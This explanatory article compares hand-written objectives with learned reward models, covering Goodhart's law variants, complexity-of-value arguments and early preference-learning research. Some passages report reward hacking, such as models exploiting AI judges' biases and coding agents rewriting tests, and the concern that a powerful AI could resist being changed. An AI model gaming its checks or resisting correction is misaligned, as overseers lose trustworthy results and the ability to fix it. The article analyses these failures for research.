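# Learned reward models, hand-written objectives and the complexity of human values: which holds up under optimisation

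## Written objectives, learned reward models and Goodhart's law

Training an AI system usually means adjusting it until its outputs score well on some measure. People can write that measure down as a formula, a rule or a piece of code, which gives a hand-specified objective. Or they can collect human judgements of outputs and train a second model, called a learned reward model, to predict those judgements. Either way, the measure is a proxy for what people actually want, and researchers have argued since the 2000s about how well such proxies hold up when a capable system optimises for them. Some argue that human values are too complex for anyone to write down. A separate worry, which applies to both kinds of measure, is Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure.

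### Two ways to score a summary

Most readers can tell a good summary from a bad one, but few could state the rule they are using. Suppose someone wants a computer to pick the best of several summaries of a forum post. A hand-written score might give points for a suitable length and for sharing keywords with the post. ROUGE, a family of formulas researchers have long used, counts the words and phrases that a summary has in common with one written by a person. Such formulas take little compute, and anyone can inspect them. They also have obvious flaws. A summary that swaps who did what to whom can still score well because its words are the same, and a good summary can score badly if it is worded differently.

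In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI learned an objective from human judgments instead of writing one by hand. They showed paid labelers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which conveyed the post more faithfully to someone who could read only the summary. They trained reward models on 64,832 of these comparisons, then measured how often each scoring method picked the same summary as a labeler. Random guessing would match the labeler 50% of the time.

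| Way of choosing between two summaries | Agreement with a labeler: summaries by a model trained on human examples | Agreement with a labeler: summaries by a model trained on human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Learned reward model (6.7 billion parameters) | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Amount copied from the post | 56.4% | 52.7% |
| Length | 56.9% | 55.8% |

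The reward model predicted labelers' choices about as well as a second human did. The formulas did slightly better than chance, except that ROUGE did no better than chance on summaries from the feedback-trained model. Labelers also agreed less with each other on those summaries, so ROUGE probably did worse partly because the pairs were harder to tell apart. The formulas are crude, so beating them does not show that no written rule could do better.

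The reward model had faults of its own, which nobody had written into it. It scored a summary above a copy with the people's roles reversed 97% of the time. But when a human editor had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the shorter version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while people chose it about 76% of the time. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, a smaller reward model usually scored a summary higher if "What should I do?" was added to the end. This is presumably because many other Reddit posts do ask for advice.

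### From choices to a score

A comparison tells the trainer only which of two summaries a person chose. To get from there to a score, Stiennon and colleagues took a language model already trained to summarise and added a final layer that outputs a single number, r, for each summary. They linked scores to choices by the Bradley-Terry rule, a standard model of paired comparisons:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

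The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. When the scores are equal, the predicted probability that people choose A is 50%. It rises to 73% when A scores one point higher and to 88% when A scores two points higher.

Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choice the person made. The penalty is about 0.13 if the model scored the chosen summary two points above the other, and about 2.13 if it scored it two points below. Over tens of thousands of comparisons, small adjustments to the parameters push the scores towards whatever pattern best predicts the choices. Only the differences between scores affect the penalty, so the zero point is arbitrary. The researchers set it so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

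The rule assumes that one number per output is enough. When two labelers disagree because they want different things from a summary, the fit treats their disagreement as noise around a common scale. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list reducing varied, context-dependent values to a single number as one of the main sources of error in reward models.

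### True objective, proxy and error

Call the true objective V: what the people concerned actually want, which nobody can write out in full. The proxy, U, is the measurable stand-in that the system is made to optimise, whether that is ROUGE or a reward model. The error, X, is the difference between them, so that

U = V + X.

Some authors flip the sign. The "proxy gap" of Wang and colleagues is the true objective minus the proxy.

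X can be systematic. If a reward model favours long summaries, X is generally positive for them, and optimising against the model will systematically select for that error. X can also come from the labels as well as the fitting. The researchers trained the labelers to judge as the researchers themselves would, and the two groups agreed on 77% of a sample of comparisons (the researchers agreed with one another on 73%). A reward model that predicted every labeler perfectly would still reproduce the labelers' mistakes.

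Written proxies have the same structure and are still in use. Developers now train language models on mathematics and programming with answer keys and unit tests. These checks may be exact, but passing a unit test is only evidence of the code's quality, which is V in this case.

### Measuring how hard a system optimises

Optimisation pressure is how strongly outcomes are selected for a high proxy score. The simplest way to apply it is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from a model, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. There is no pressure at n = 1, and raising n increases it without changing the model.

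Reinforcement learning applies optimisation pressure by changing the model. The model produces outputs, the proxy scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely.

Researchers commonly measure the resulting shift with the KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence). If p is the distribution of outputs before optimisation and q the distribution after it, then

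KL(q‖p) = the average, over outputs y drawn from q, of log( q(y) / p(y) ).

The KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives an example in which a sampler draws outputs until one falls in a chosen set. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of that set's original probability, so accepting only the top thousandth of outputs gives a divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

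Best-of-n is a little less selective than that, since the best of 1,000 draws sometimes falls outside the top thousandth. Its usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 1.2 nats at n = 8, 3.2 at n = 64 and about 5.9 at n = 1,000. Getting to 10 nats takes some 60,000 draws.

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula, which papers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n gets, the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly right when the n draws are unlikely to contain repeats, which is normally the case unless the text is very short.

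*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same amount of optimisation. A model can drift in ways unrelated to the score, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour greatly. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, though it is a reasonable measure within a single method.

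Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty from the reward during reinforcement learning, partly to keep the outputs varied and partly to keep them close to the kind of summaries they had trained the reward model on.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once it is used for control. The familiar wording about measures and targets came later, and Gao and colleagues credit it to Keith Hoskin in 1996. Neither version explains why the collapse happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

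In **regressional Goodhart**, selecting for a high proxy score U selects for both high true value V and high error X, where X is U minus V. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball coach who picks players by height alone and gets tall players who are, on average, less good than their height suggested. Likewise, the summary that a reward model scores highest owes its score partly to quality and partly to luck.

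The size of the effect is easy to work out in the simplest case. Let V and X be independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero. Then, in a result that Gao and colleagues use, the expected true value at a proxy score u is

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

With equal variances, an output that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. Halving the score corrects the estimate but leaves the same output ranked first, because average V still rises with U. This result depends on the shape of the error. According to the analysis in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), V can fall among the highest values of U if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially.

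**Extremal error** occurs when strong selection pushes outcomes out of the range in which anyone observed the link between U and V. A formula that counts keywords may rank ordinary summaries sensibly and still give its highest score to a bare list of keywords. For a learned proxy, Gao and colleagues imagine a reward model trained on examples in which longer answers were always better, so that it keeps rewarding length far past the point where length helps. In other experiments, they had seen models give very long answers where a short one was preferable. *Embedded Agency* likens regressional error to interpolation and extremal error to extrapolation. Extremal error is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply outside the familiar range with no warning inside it.

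In the **causal** case, U and V are correlated but U doesn't cause V, so an intervention that raises U can leave V unchanged. A teacher who drills pupils in exam technique raises their marks without teaching them more of the subject. Similarly, if informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no more informative. Here length never made answers more informative, whereas in the extremal case it did, up to a point.

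In the **adversarial** form, another agent with its own goals acts on the proxy. In the standard example, which may be apocryphal, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras. An example with a learned proxy is a language model that writes its answers to exploit the known biases of the AI judge grading them. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that the trends they measured might break down once models were capable of them. Four years later, the survey by Wang and colleagues lists the manipulation of judges and the rewriting of tests by coding agents as separate categories of reward hacking, the general term for getting a high proxy score by means that do not serve V.

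### Describing values, learning them and optimising for them

Disputes about AI and human values often conflate three questions: whether anyone can describe the values in full, whether a model can learn them from people, and whether the resulting proxy stays accurate when it is optimised. The complexity of value, the claim that no short description of a goal captures what humans value, concerns the first question. The fragility of value, the claim that optimising a slightly wrong version of those values loses most of what matters, concerns the third. On the second, the agreement rates for summaries show that a model can learn a standard that nobody managed to put in a formula, at least for short texts and about as well as one labeler predicts another.

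Agreement on ordinary outputs does not show that a learned reward model is safe to optimise, because the model may still fail on the outputs that selection favours. A hypothetical reward model might score 999 in every 1,000 outputs correctly but give its highest score to the remaining one, which is gibberish. Someone who checks 100 random outputs will find nothing wrong about 90% of the time, and a user who takes a single output will almost never see gibberish. But a user who takes the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs will get gibberish 63% of the time, and with 5,000 outputs the figure rises to more than 99%.

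A proxy can also hold up under optimisation despite low average accuracy. If the error is normal, independent of V and has nine times V's variance, the proxy correlates with V at only about 0.32 and looks nearly useless for judging any one output. Yet by the regressional formula, each extra point of U still raises the expected value of V by a tenth of a point, however far the optimisation goes. The outcome depends on where the large errors lie, and an average accuracy figure contains almost no information about that. Stiennon and colleagues ran into this problem in 2020 when they optimised heavily against an earlier version of their reward model, and labelers liked the resulting summaries less as the predicted preference rose.

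## The argument that human values are too complex to write down (2007-2014)

The claim that nobody can write out human values in full predates the reward models that score language. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in San Francisco, developed it in blog posts from 2007 onwards, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought it to a wider audience in 2014. Both were thinking about a future AI system far more capable than people, which would pursue whatever goal its programmers had coded. No such system existed to experiment on, so they argued from thought experiments, evolutionary biology and a little information theory.

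### The burning building

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which does not understand language. Its user specifies which outcomes to favour, and the device makes them more likely by resetting time when other things happen. In the example, the user is in a wheelchair and their mother is trapped in a burning building. They hold up her photograph so that the device's scanners can identify her body, and they set it to favour outcomes in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, an outcome that scores very well although she is dead. The device also has a regret button, and it almost always resets a future in which the user presses it. But a falling beam kills the user before they can press the button, so this rule does not trigger a reset.

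The arithmetic is simple. If an outcome o would ordinarily have probability P(o), and the device resets it with probability r(o), then its final probability is proportional to

P(o) · (1 − r(o)).

In Yudkowsky's example of a fair coin, a 99% reset probability for heads and 1% for tails turns even odds into 99 to 1 in favour of tails. For the fire, suppose a neighbour has a 1 in 100 chance of carrying the mother 30 metres away, and an explosion has a 1 in a million chance of throwing her 200 metres (both numbers are invented). The rescue starts out 10,000 times as likely, and that ratio doesn't change if the device treats all distances beyond 20 metres alike. The explosion becomes the likelier outcome only if the device is more than 10,000 times as likely to keep an outcome at 200 metres as one at 30. Yudkowsky's user asked for as much distance as possible, so strong enough selection will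 favour the lethal explosion. Distance from the fire is therefore a reasonable proxy for safety only when selection is weak.

If the user patches the wish to forbid explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user also cares whether she is burned or the rescue traumatises her, and would accept the death of the family dog only if nothing else could save her. Each of these preferences needs its own clause, and with each clause the wish comes closer to a table of the user's verdicts on every possible course of events. People overlook this because they never consider the plans they would reject. A human rescuer who hears "Get my mother out of the building!" shares enough of the speaker's values to fill in the rest. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish smaller than an entire human morality is safe.

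Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for this kind of failure, in which a system achieves its programmers' stated goal in a way that violates what they meant. In an example from his *Superintelligence* (2014), a system told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. In an interview for Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), Bostrom suggested that a system given happiness itself as a goal might put electrodes in people's pleasure centres. An account of the book by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, attributes the programmers' mistake to the natural filters through which people think about goals, which lead someone who hears "make people smile" to think of jokes.

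### How long a description would have to be

When Yudkowsky calls values complex, he means that even their shortest description is long. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string s, written K(s), is the length of the shortest computer program that prints s and then stops. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. Changing the programming language changes K(s) by at most a constant, which hardly matters for long strings.

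A person's values could be represented as a string that records every judgement they would make about every possible outcome. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest complete rule for what that person wants. Yudkowsky accepted that this length is finite, since a brain is finite, but denied that it is small. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* likewise states that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity.

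One reason to think human values are too complex to write down is that people seem to want so many things for their own sake. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a later and more careful statement of the thesis on an explanatory wiki, quotes a list by the philosopher William Frankena that includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Treating one of these as only a means to another, such as freedom as a means to happiness, can leave it unprotected. A little more freedom may make someone a little happier, but a system that optimised only for happiness and had enough power would do better with a great many brains set to maximum happiness, and would have no reason to preserve freedom.

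*Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) explains why human values are so varied. Natural selection has a single criterion, the number of gene copies an organism leaves. An animal's brain cannot foresee that eating fat in autumn will lead to offspring the next summer, so brains evolved to find fat rewarding, along with sex, status, allies and the discovery of useful truths. When humans later became able to plan, they planned to get these rewards rather than to leave more gene copies, which is why they invented contraception. Yudkowsky calls the result "a thousand shards of desire".

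This supports the claim that people have many values, but a list of twenty drives would still be short if each drive had a short definition. Most of the length has to come from the definitions, which an example on Arbital illustrates better. A programmer tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI system, which first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After a correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. The programmer explains that relationships should be real, and the system asks what makes a relationship good. None of the programmer's answers follows from the earlier ones, so each adds to the description.

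Arbital also argues by counting that most long strings have no short description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings. Among all strings of 1,000 bytes, only about one in 2^80 has a description of 990 bytes or less. (The page gives 1 in 1,024, which is the figure for saving ten bits, not ten bytes.) This is a weak reason to think human values are incompressible, since they were not drawn at random from the set of all strings. Long tables of planetary motions, for example, follow from a few laws.

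No general procedure computes K, so failing to find a short program for human values doesn't prove that none exists. Failed attempts to reduce value to a single principle are better evidence. Jeremy Bentham tried to reduce all value to pleasure, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber tried to reduce it to progress in compressing sensory information. Arbital presents both as cautionary examples but states that there is no central demonstration that every such proposal must fail.

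### A future without boredom

The length of a description doesn't determine how much error it can tolerate. A photograph takes millions of bits to record exactly, yet it stays recognisable after losing most of its detail. A password is short, but one wrong character makes it useless. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that human values are fragile in the same way as a password.

The main example is a mind with almost every human value except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It would look for the best possible experience and then replay it until the end of time. To see how one omission can do so much damage, suppose there are a million moments to fill and a million different experiences to choose from. The best experience is worth 100 points and each of the others is worth 99.

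| Plan | Score without boredom | Score if each repeat is worth half the one before |
|---|---|---|
| A different experience every time | about 99 million | about 99 million |
| The best experience, a million times | 100 million | 200 |

A system that scores plans by the middle column will choose endless repetition for a gain of about 1%. Measured by the last column, that choice loses more than 99.999% of the value. This is another case of extremal error. The two scores are the same for any plan that never repeats itself, so testing the system on short, varied plans would not reveal the error.

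*Value is Fragile* describes two more omissions of this kind. In one future, a mind enjoys the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends without doing either. In the other, a system makes real discoveries but is not conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky was not sure that the second is possible. He claimed that at least two omissions would each be fatal, but not that all of them would be. In a companion essay, *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the human qualities without which most of the future's expected value would be lost. Boredom is also hard to specify, because it should not apply to activities such as breathing, which nobody wants to get bored with.

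Readers objected that boredom would emerge on its own, since any system that never tried anything new would get stuck and fail. Yudkowsky had anticipated this objection, arguing that a system that maximises some fixed quantity will explore only as long as exploring helps it find a better option, and will then spend its time on the best one found. Humans, however, keep wanting novelty for its own sake. In the comments on the essay, which LessWrong lists as *What is human morals and metamorals?*, he rated the chance that an evolved alien species would share this trait as medium. He rated the chance for a system built to maximise paperclips as low, and gave no calculation for either rating.

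The economist Robin Hanson, commenting in the same thread, had read all the posts leading up to the essay and still disagreed with its conclusion. He asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky replied that evolution's path looks fortunate only because people judge it by the values it gave them. Another commenter accepted that relentless optimisation of an imprecise goal would probably yield a dull universe, but pointed out that this requires one system to gain and keep an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. Competing systems would limit how far any of them could push its own goal. Yudkowsky's argument does seem to depend on one system having such an advantage, and his cases assume that one does.

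Showing that critical omissions exist also does not show that a given mistake is likely to be one. In Arbital's example, a system with 950 of the 1,000 bytes needed to define worthwhile happiness may achieve none of the value, rather than the 95% one might expect. Those figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured anything of the kind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later took up the question of how far fragility extends beyond the chosen examples.

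### The argument in steps

The essays scatter their reasoning over many posts, but the argument they add up to has five premises.

1. People value many different things for their own sake, and no short rule generates the whole set.
2. A capable system pursues the goal it has. Its intelligence does not lead it to adopt values that its programmers left out.
3. Some omissions are critical: a system that optimises hard for a goal with such a gap produces a future with almost no value.
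4. Programmers who write the goal by hand cannot foresee which of their values will matter, so their version will probably have a critical gap.
5. The system is powerful enough to get its way, and nobody can correct the goal afterwards.

Philosophers and AI researchers call the second premise the orthogonality thesis. The premises support separate conclusions, and a person can accept one conclusion while rejecting the others.

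| Conclusion | Premises needed | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity: no short description of a goal captures what humans value | 1 | A short rule that people would accept on reflection |
| Fragility: optimising a slightly wrong version loses most of what matters | 2, 3 and 5 | Omissions that cost only their own small share of the value, or rivals that keep any one system in check |
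| Practical failure: a hand-written goal will end badly | 2, 3, 4 and 5 | A chance to observe the failure and repair the goal |

Complexity makes practical failure more likely, because a longer specification leaves more room for mistakes, but it does not guarantee failure. Programmers manage to write operating systems with millions of lines of code, mostly by running them, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom thought this process would not work for a sufficiently powerful AI system, because the system might act irreversibly or resist being changed. Much of the argument's pessimism therefore comes from the last premise, which concerns the system's power rather than the content of human values.

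### Could the values be simple after all?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote often on LessWrong, asked why it would be a mistake for someone to think that their own values are simple. People seem from their behaviour to have a great many values, but he suggested that they might discard most of them if they reflected for long enough.

The evolutionary story explains why people have so many desires but not which of them they would keep, so it does not answer him. One reply is that a brain contains so much detail that all of it is very unlikely to reduce to a short rule. But some of that detail is not part of anyone's values. People with Tourette's syndrome do not value their tics, and few gamblers value how easily they get hooked. Defenders of complexity need a further reason to think that a description of what remains would still be long. Asking people whether they would give up boredom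 or sympathy on reflection goes some way towards providing one, though a determined utilitarian might say yes.

A different challenge came from a commenter on *Value is Fragile*, who observed that the evaluation function of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about 8,000 parts. If someone deleted them all, engineers could rebuild something as good from the aim of winning at chess. Human values might likewise be the details of a simpler purpose, but that purpose is hard to name. The obvious candidate is leaving copies of one's genes, which hardly anyone wants above all else. Another commenter replied that if Deep Blue had loved its 8,000 parts for their own sake, losing them would have been a disaster from its point of view, whatever its programmers wanted.

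Even if Wei Dai is right, programmers gain less than one might hope. Someone who values only pleasure has a single value, but would still have to define pleasure well enough to rule out a universe of tiny programs receiving rewards. A commenter on the Arbital page similarly argued that even if every human were certain that they wanted only as much diamond as possible, they would still not be ready to commit irrevocably to one specification of that goal.

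The LessWrong post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* accepts the complexity thesis but argues that complex values can lead to simple futures. If so, a monotonous future would not by itself prove that someone had left a value out.

### The limit set by the genome

The size of the human genome limits how much of human value can be inborn. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and so carries at most two bits, which gives a maximum of about 750 megabytes. That also has to include the instructions for building the body, so the part concerned with motivation must be far smaller.

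That rules out the idea that inborn values are too complicated for any computer to store, but a full description of them could still be very long. A page of program code is about 3 kilobytes, so the bound leaves room for 250,000 pages. The bound also covers only what is inborn. Language, upbringing, religion and the people someone has loved all add information that is not in the genome. Identical twins start with almost the same DNA and can end up with different politics and different ideas of a good life.

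This reply is a problem for anyone who thinks machines cannot acquire human values. If much of the content of those values comes from experience, then a fairly compact starting design can absorb complicated values from its surroundings, because every child does so. However, nobody knows how to write the equivalent design for a machine. Children do not adopt every value they encounter, and the inborn part of their design may matter a great deal in determining which ones they keep.

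Arbital discusses an odder loophole that Kolmogorov complexity allows. A very short program might in principle pick out human values by simulating whole evolutionary histories until one produced a species much like humanity. It would need an absurd amount of computing power, and it would create and discard billions of thinking beings. Arbital therefore restricts the thesis to methods that developers could acceptably use. The restriction is sensible, since a short program is no help if nobody can find it or run it, but it means that the argument was never quite about description length alone.

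### Short descriptions that point to people

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay contains a short wish that he considered safe: "I wish for you to do what I should wish for." It works only with a genie that already shares the speaker's standards of judgement, so all the difficulty lies in building that genie. But the wish shows that he was objecting to direct specification, in which programmers state the content of the goal, rather than indirect specification, in which they state where to find it.

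In information theory, the conditional complexity K(s|d) is the length of the shortest program that prints s given d as input. A program that prints a dictionary from scratch is long, but one that copies a dictionary from its input is short. Similarly, K(values) may be very large while K(values | access to people) is modest. Human brains and behaviour already contain the information, so programmers do not have to type it in.

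Arbital's statement of the thesis includes this exception, since it rules out only a "simple and non-meta solution". In a comment, the page's author listed what counts as "meta". The list included coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI system should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. It also included a system that learns human values from labelled data and asks about ambiguous cases. The page compares defining worthwhile happiness by hand to writing a formal rule that recognises which pictures contain cats, and calls both impossible. Programmers did get computers to recognise cats, by training them on labelled pictures. The comparison was meant to show that hand-coding is hopeless, and it doesn't rule out learning human values from data.

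Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), the short version of the longer paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, explicitly recommends that a superintelligent system learn human values in detail and use them as the basis for further reflection. It describes the problem of making such a system beneficial as solvable, "but not simply or trivially so". By 2015 this was a familiar response. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) opens with the difficulty of coding values directly and cites proposals from 2011 and 2012 for agents that would learn them during development, much as children do.

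By May 2024, language models could discuss human values fluently, and people were arguing about whether the old argument had failed. That month Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that the essay is about how much information it takes to describe human values. He wrote that this matters for what a superintelligence has to want, not for what it could predict or understand, and he rejected the reading that the essay predicted machines would never understand what people want.

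Arbital points out that learning values from labelled examples is not a complete solution, because the examples may not contain every distinction that matters. If all the happy people in the training data are also conscious, the labels don't show that consciousness is required. The page also contrasts values with factual reasoning, which has a simple core of preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. Selection for finding fruit and avoiding snakes gave humans enough of that core to work out general relativity. If values have no such core, a system that handles many moral problems well may still get the next unfamiliar one wrong.

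## Learning the objective from people instead of writing it (up to 2018)

While Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued that nobody could write human values down, machine-learning researchers were working on ways to avoid writing objectives, mostly for practical reasons. Reinforcement learning works well in video games because they have a built-in score, but a task like clearing a table with a robot has none.

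One reason to expect learning to succeed where writing had failed was that people often recognise a good outcome they cannot define. Most people can judge a backflip from a video, even though few could describe one in terms of joint angles and speeds. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) argued that machine learning had already learned fuzzy visual concepts from enough labelled pictures, and could reasonably be expected to learn a user's intentions too.

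Examples can also contain far more detail than a designer could write down. Leike and colleagues estimated that the feature films on the Internet Movie Database total about 500,000 hours and that annotating all of them would cost around $50 million. Writing a specification of everything those films show about what people want would be impossible on any budget.

A learned objective should also be easier to repair. Each clause added to a wish for Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump covers only the case its author had in mind, but one labelled example of a bad outcome can lead a model to score similar outcomes lower, including ones nobody listed. This works only if the model groups similar outcomes much as a person would.

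### Working backwards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning finds behaviour that scores well under a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning takes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell presented three algorithms for doing this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

Ng and Russell found that far too many reward functions fit the observed behaviour. Suppose a driver always takes the coast road instead of the motorway. Rewards of 5 for the coast road and 3 for the motorway explain this, and so do 5 and 4.9. Zero for both also fits, because a driver who wants nothing has no reason to avoid the coast road. They suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, this rule gives the coast road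 1 and the motorway 0. A computer can find this answer efficiently, but choosing the widest margin is a convention, and the driver may have had only a slight preference.

For some purposes the ambiguity is harmless. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered tasks such as driving, where people can show what they want but struggle to write down how to trade speed against safety. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from the car ahead. Let w be the unknown weights, and let μ be the average total of each feature over a drive, so that the drive is worth w·μ on average. If the weights have length at most 1 and the learner's averages lie within a distance ε of the expert's, then

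|w·μ(expert) − w·μ(learner)| ≤ ε

for every possible w. The learner therefore does almost as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, without anyone finding out what that standard is.

Somebody still has to list the features. If the list omits distance from cyclists, a learner can match the expert on every listed feature and still drive far too close to cyclists. The guarantee also applies only to the environment in which the expert drove. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, still describe the problem as "inherently ill-posed", because reward functions that explain the same behaviour equally well can call for different behaviour in a new environment.

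Demonstrations also have limits, because people cannot demonstrate every behaviour they want from a machine, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. Demonstrating can also be a slow way to communicate. Leike and colleagues remark that it is much easier to ask for coffee at 8 every morning than to make it at 8 several days in a row and hope that the machine infers the reason.

### A written reward as evidence

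*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) kept the written reward but changed how the robot uses it. In the paper's running example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her reward function works when she tests it on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot then encounters lava, which she never thought about.

A robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treated the written reward as an observation, made in a particular context, about what Alice really wants. They assumed that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they have in mind:

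P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour it produces in training)

The number β represents how skilled the designer is. Bayes' rule then converts this into a probability for each candidate true reward.

Suppose the true value of a lava square could be −10, 0 or +10 points (the numbers are invented). No training map contains lava, so all three values predict Alice's choice of written reward equally well, and that choice provides no evidence about which value is right. Now suppose crossing two lava squares saves four points' worth of travel. If the three values are equally likely, their average is zero, and a robot that maximises the average reward will cross despite its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst of the candidate rewards, under which crossing loses 20 points to save four, so the robot goes round.

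They tested the method on simulated maps with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. Robots using it entered lava in fewer runs than robots that took the reward literally, even when they received only 50 raw sensor readings per square and no label for lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on the familiar terrain types, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. The method also helped when two sensors agreed throughout training but disagreed about lava, as the robot headed for a target on which both agreed.

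In these tests, the researchers chose the faulty rewards themselves instead of having human designers write them, and they acknowledged that their model of designers' errors was simple and left out systematic bias. The robot also needs to know which environments the designer had in mind and, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes explicit, which other rewards the designer could have written. Planning for the worst case makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, whether it is lava or a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would eventually need to ask the designer questions. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) explores another option, in which designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and the algorithm combines them. This made the designers' work easier and led to better behaviour.

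### Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip

The approach that later spread to language models dispenses with both the written reward and the demonstration. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, asked people only to say which of two short video clips they preferred. Three processes ran at the same time:

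1. An agent acted in a game or a physics simulation, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to collect more predicted reward.
2. The system picked pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sent them to a person. The person chose the better clip, declared a tie or said that they could not tell.
3. A neural network, the reward model, adjusted its predictions to fit all the choices collected so far.

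The reward model used the Bradley-Terry rule, scoring each clip by adding up the predicted rewards at each moment in it. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted chance of a choice never goes above 95% or below 5%. They trained several reward models and mostly asked people about the clips on which those models disagreed most, although in some tasks this did worse than picking clips at random.

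People typically answered in three to five seconds. They saw well under 1% of what the agent did, which made the method affordable. The researchers estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for 5,000 labels at the US minimum wage.

The researchers first used tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used to measure success. They also ran versions in which a program used the hidden reward to answer the comparisons, which shows how well the method works when every answer is correct.

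| Task | Result compared with training on the hidden reward |
|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | Nearly as good with 700 comparisons; slightly better with 1,400 answered by the program |
| Enduro (overtaking cars) | Better with human comparisons |
| BeamRider and Pong | Equal or close with 3,300 comparisons answered by the program |
| Seaquest | Close in the end, but slower, with the program's answers |
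| Qbert | Close in the end with the program's answers; never got past the first level with human ones |
| Space Invaders and Breakout | Worse, though the agents improved substantially |

A learned reward sometimes worked better than the one it was meant to recover. In Enduro, the game awards points for passing cars, which an agent that starts by acting at random rarely manages. The human labelers tended to prefer any progress towards passing, so the agent had something to learn from much earlier. In a task with a four-legged robot, the researchers asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this worked better than a hand-written bonus for standing upright.

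Each result with human comparisons comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The researchers' accounts of the weak results also differ somewhat. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in games like Qbert and Breakout, but the joint paper reports Breakout scores of 20, or 50 with enough labels.

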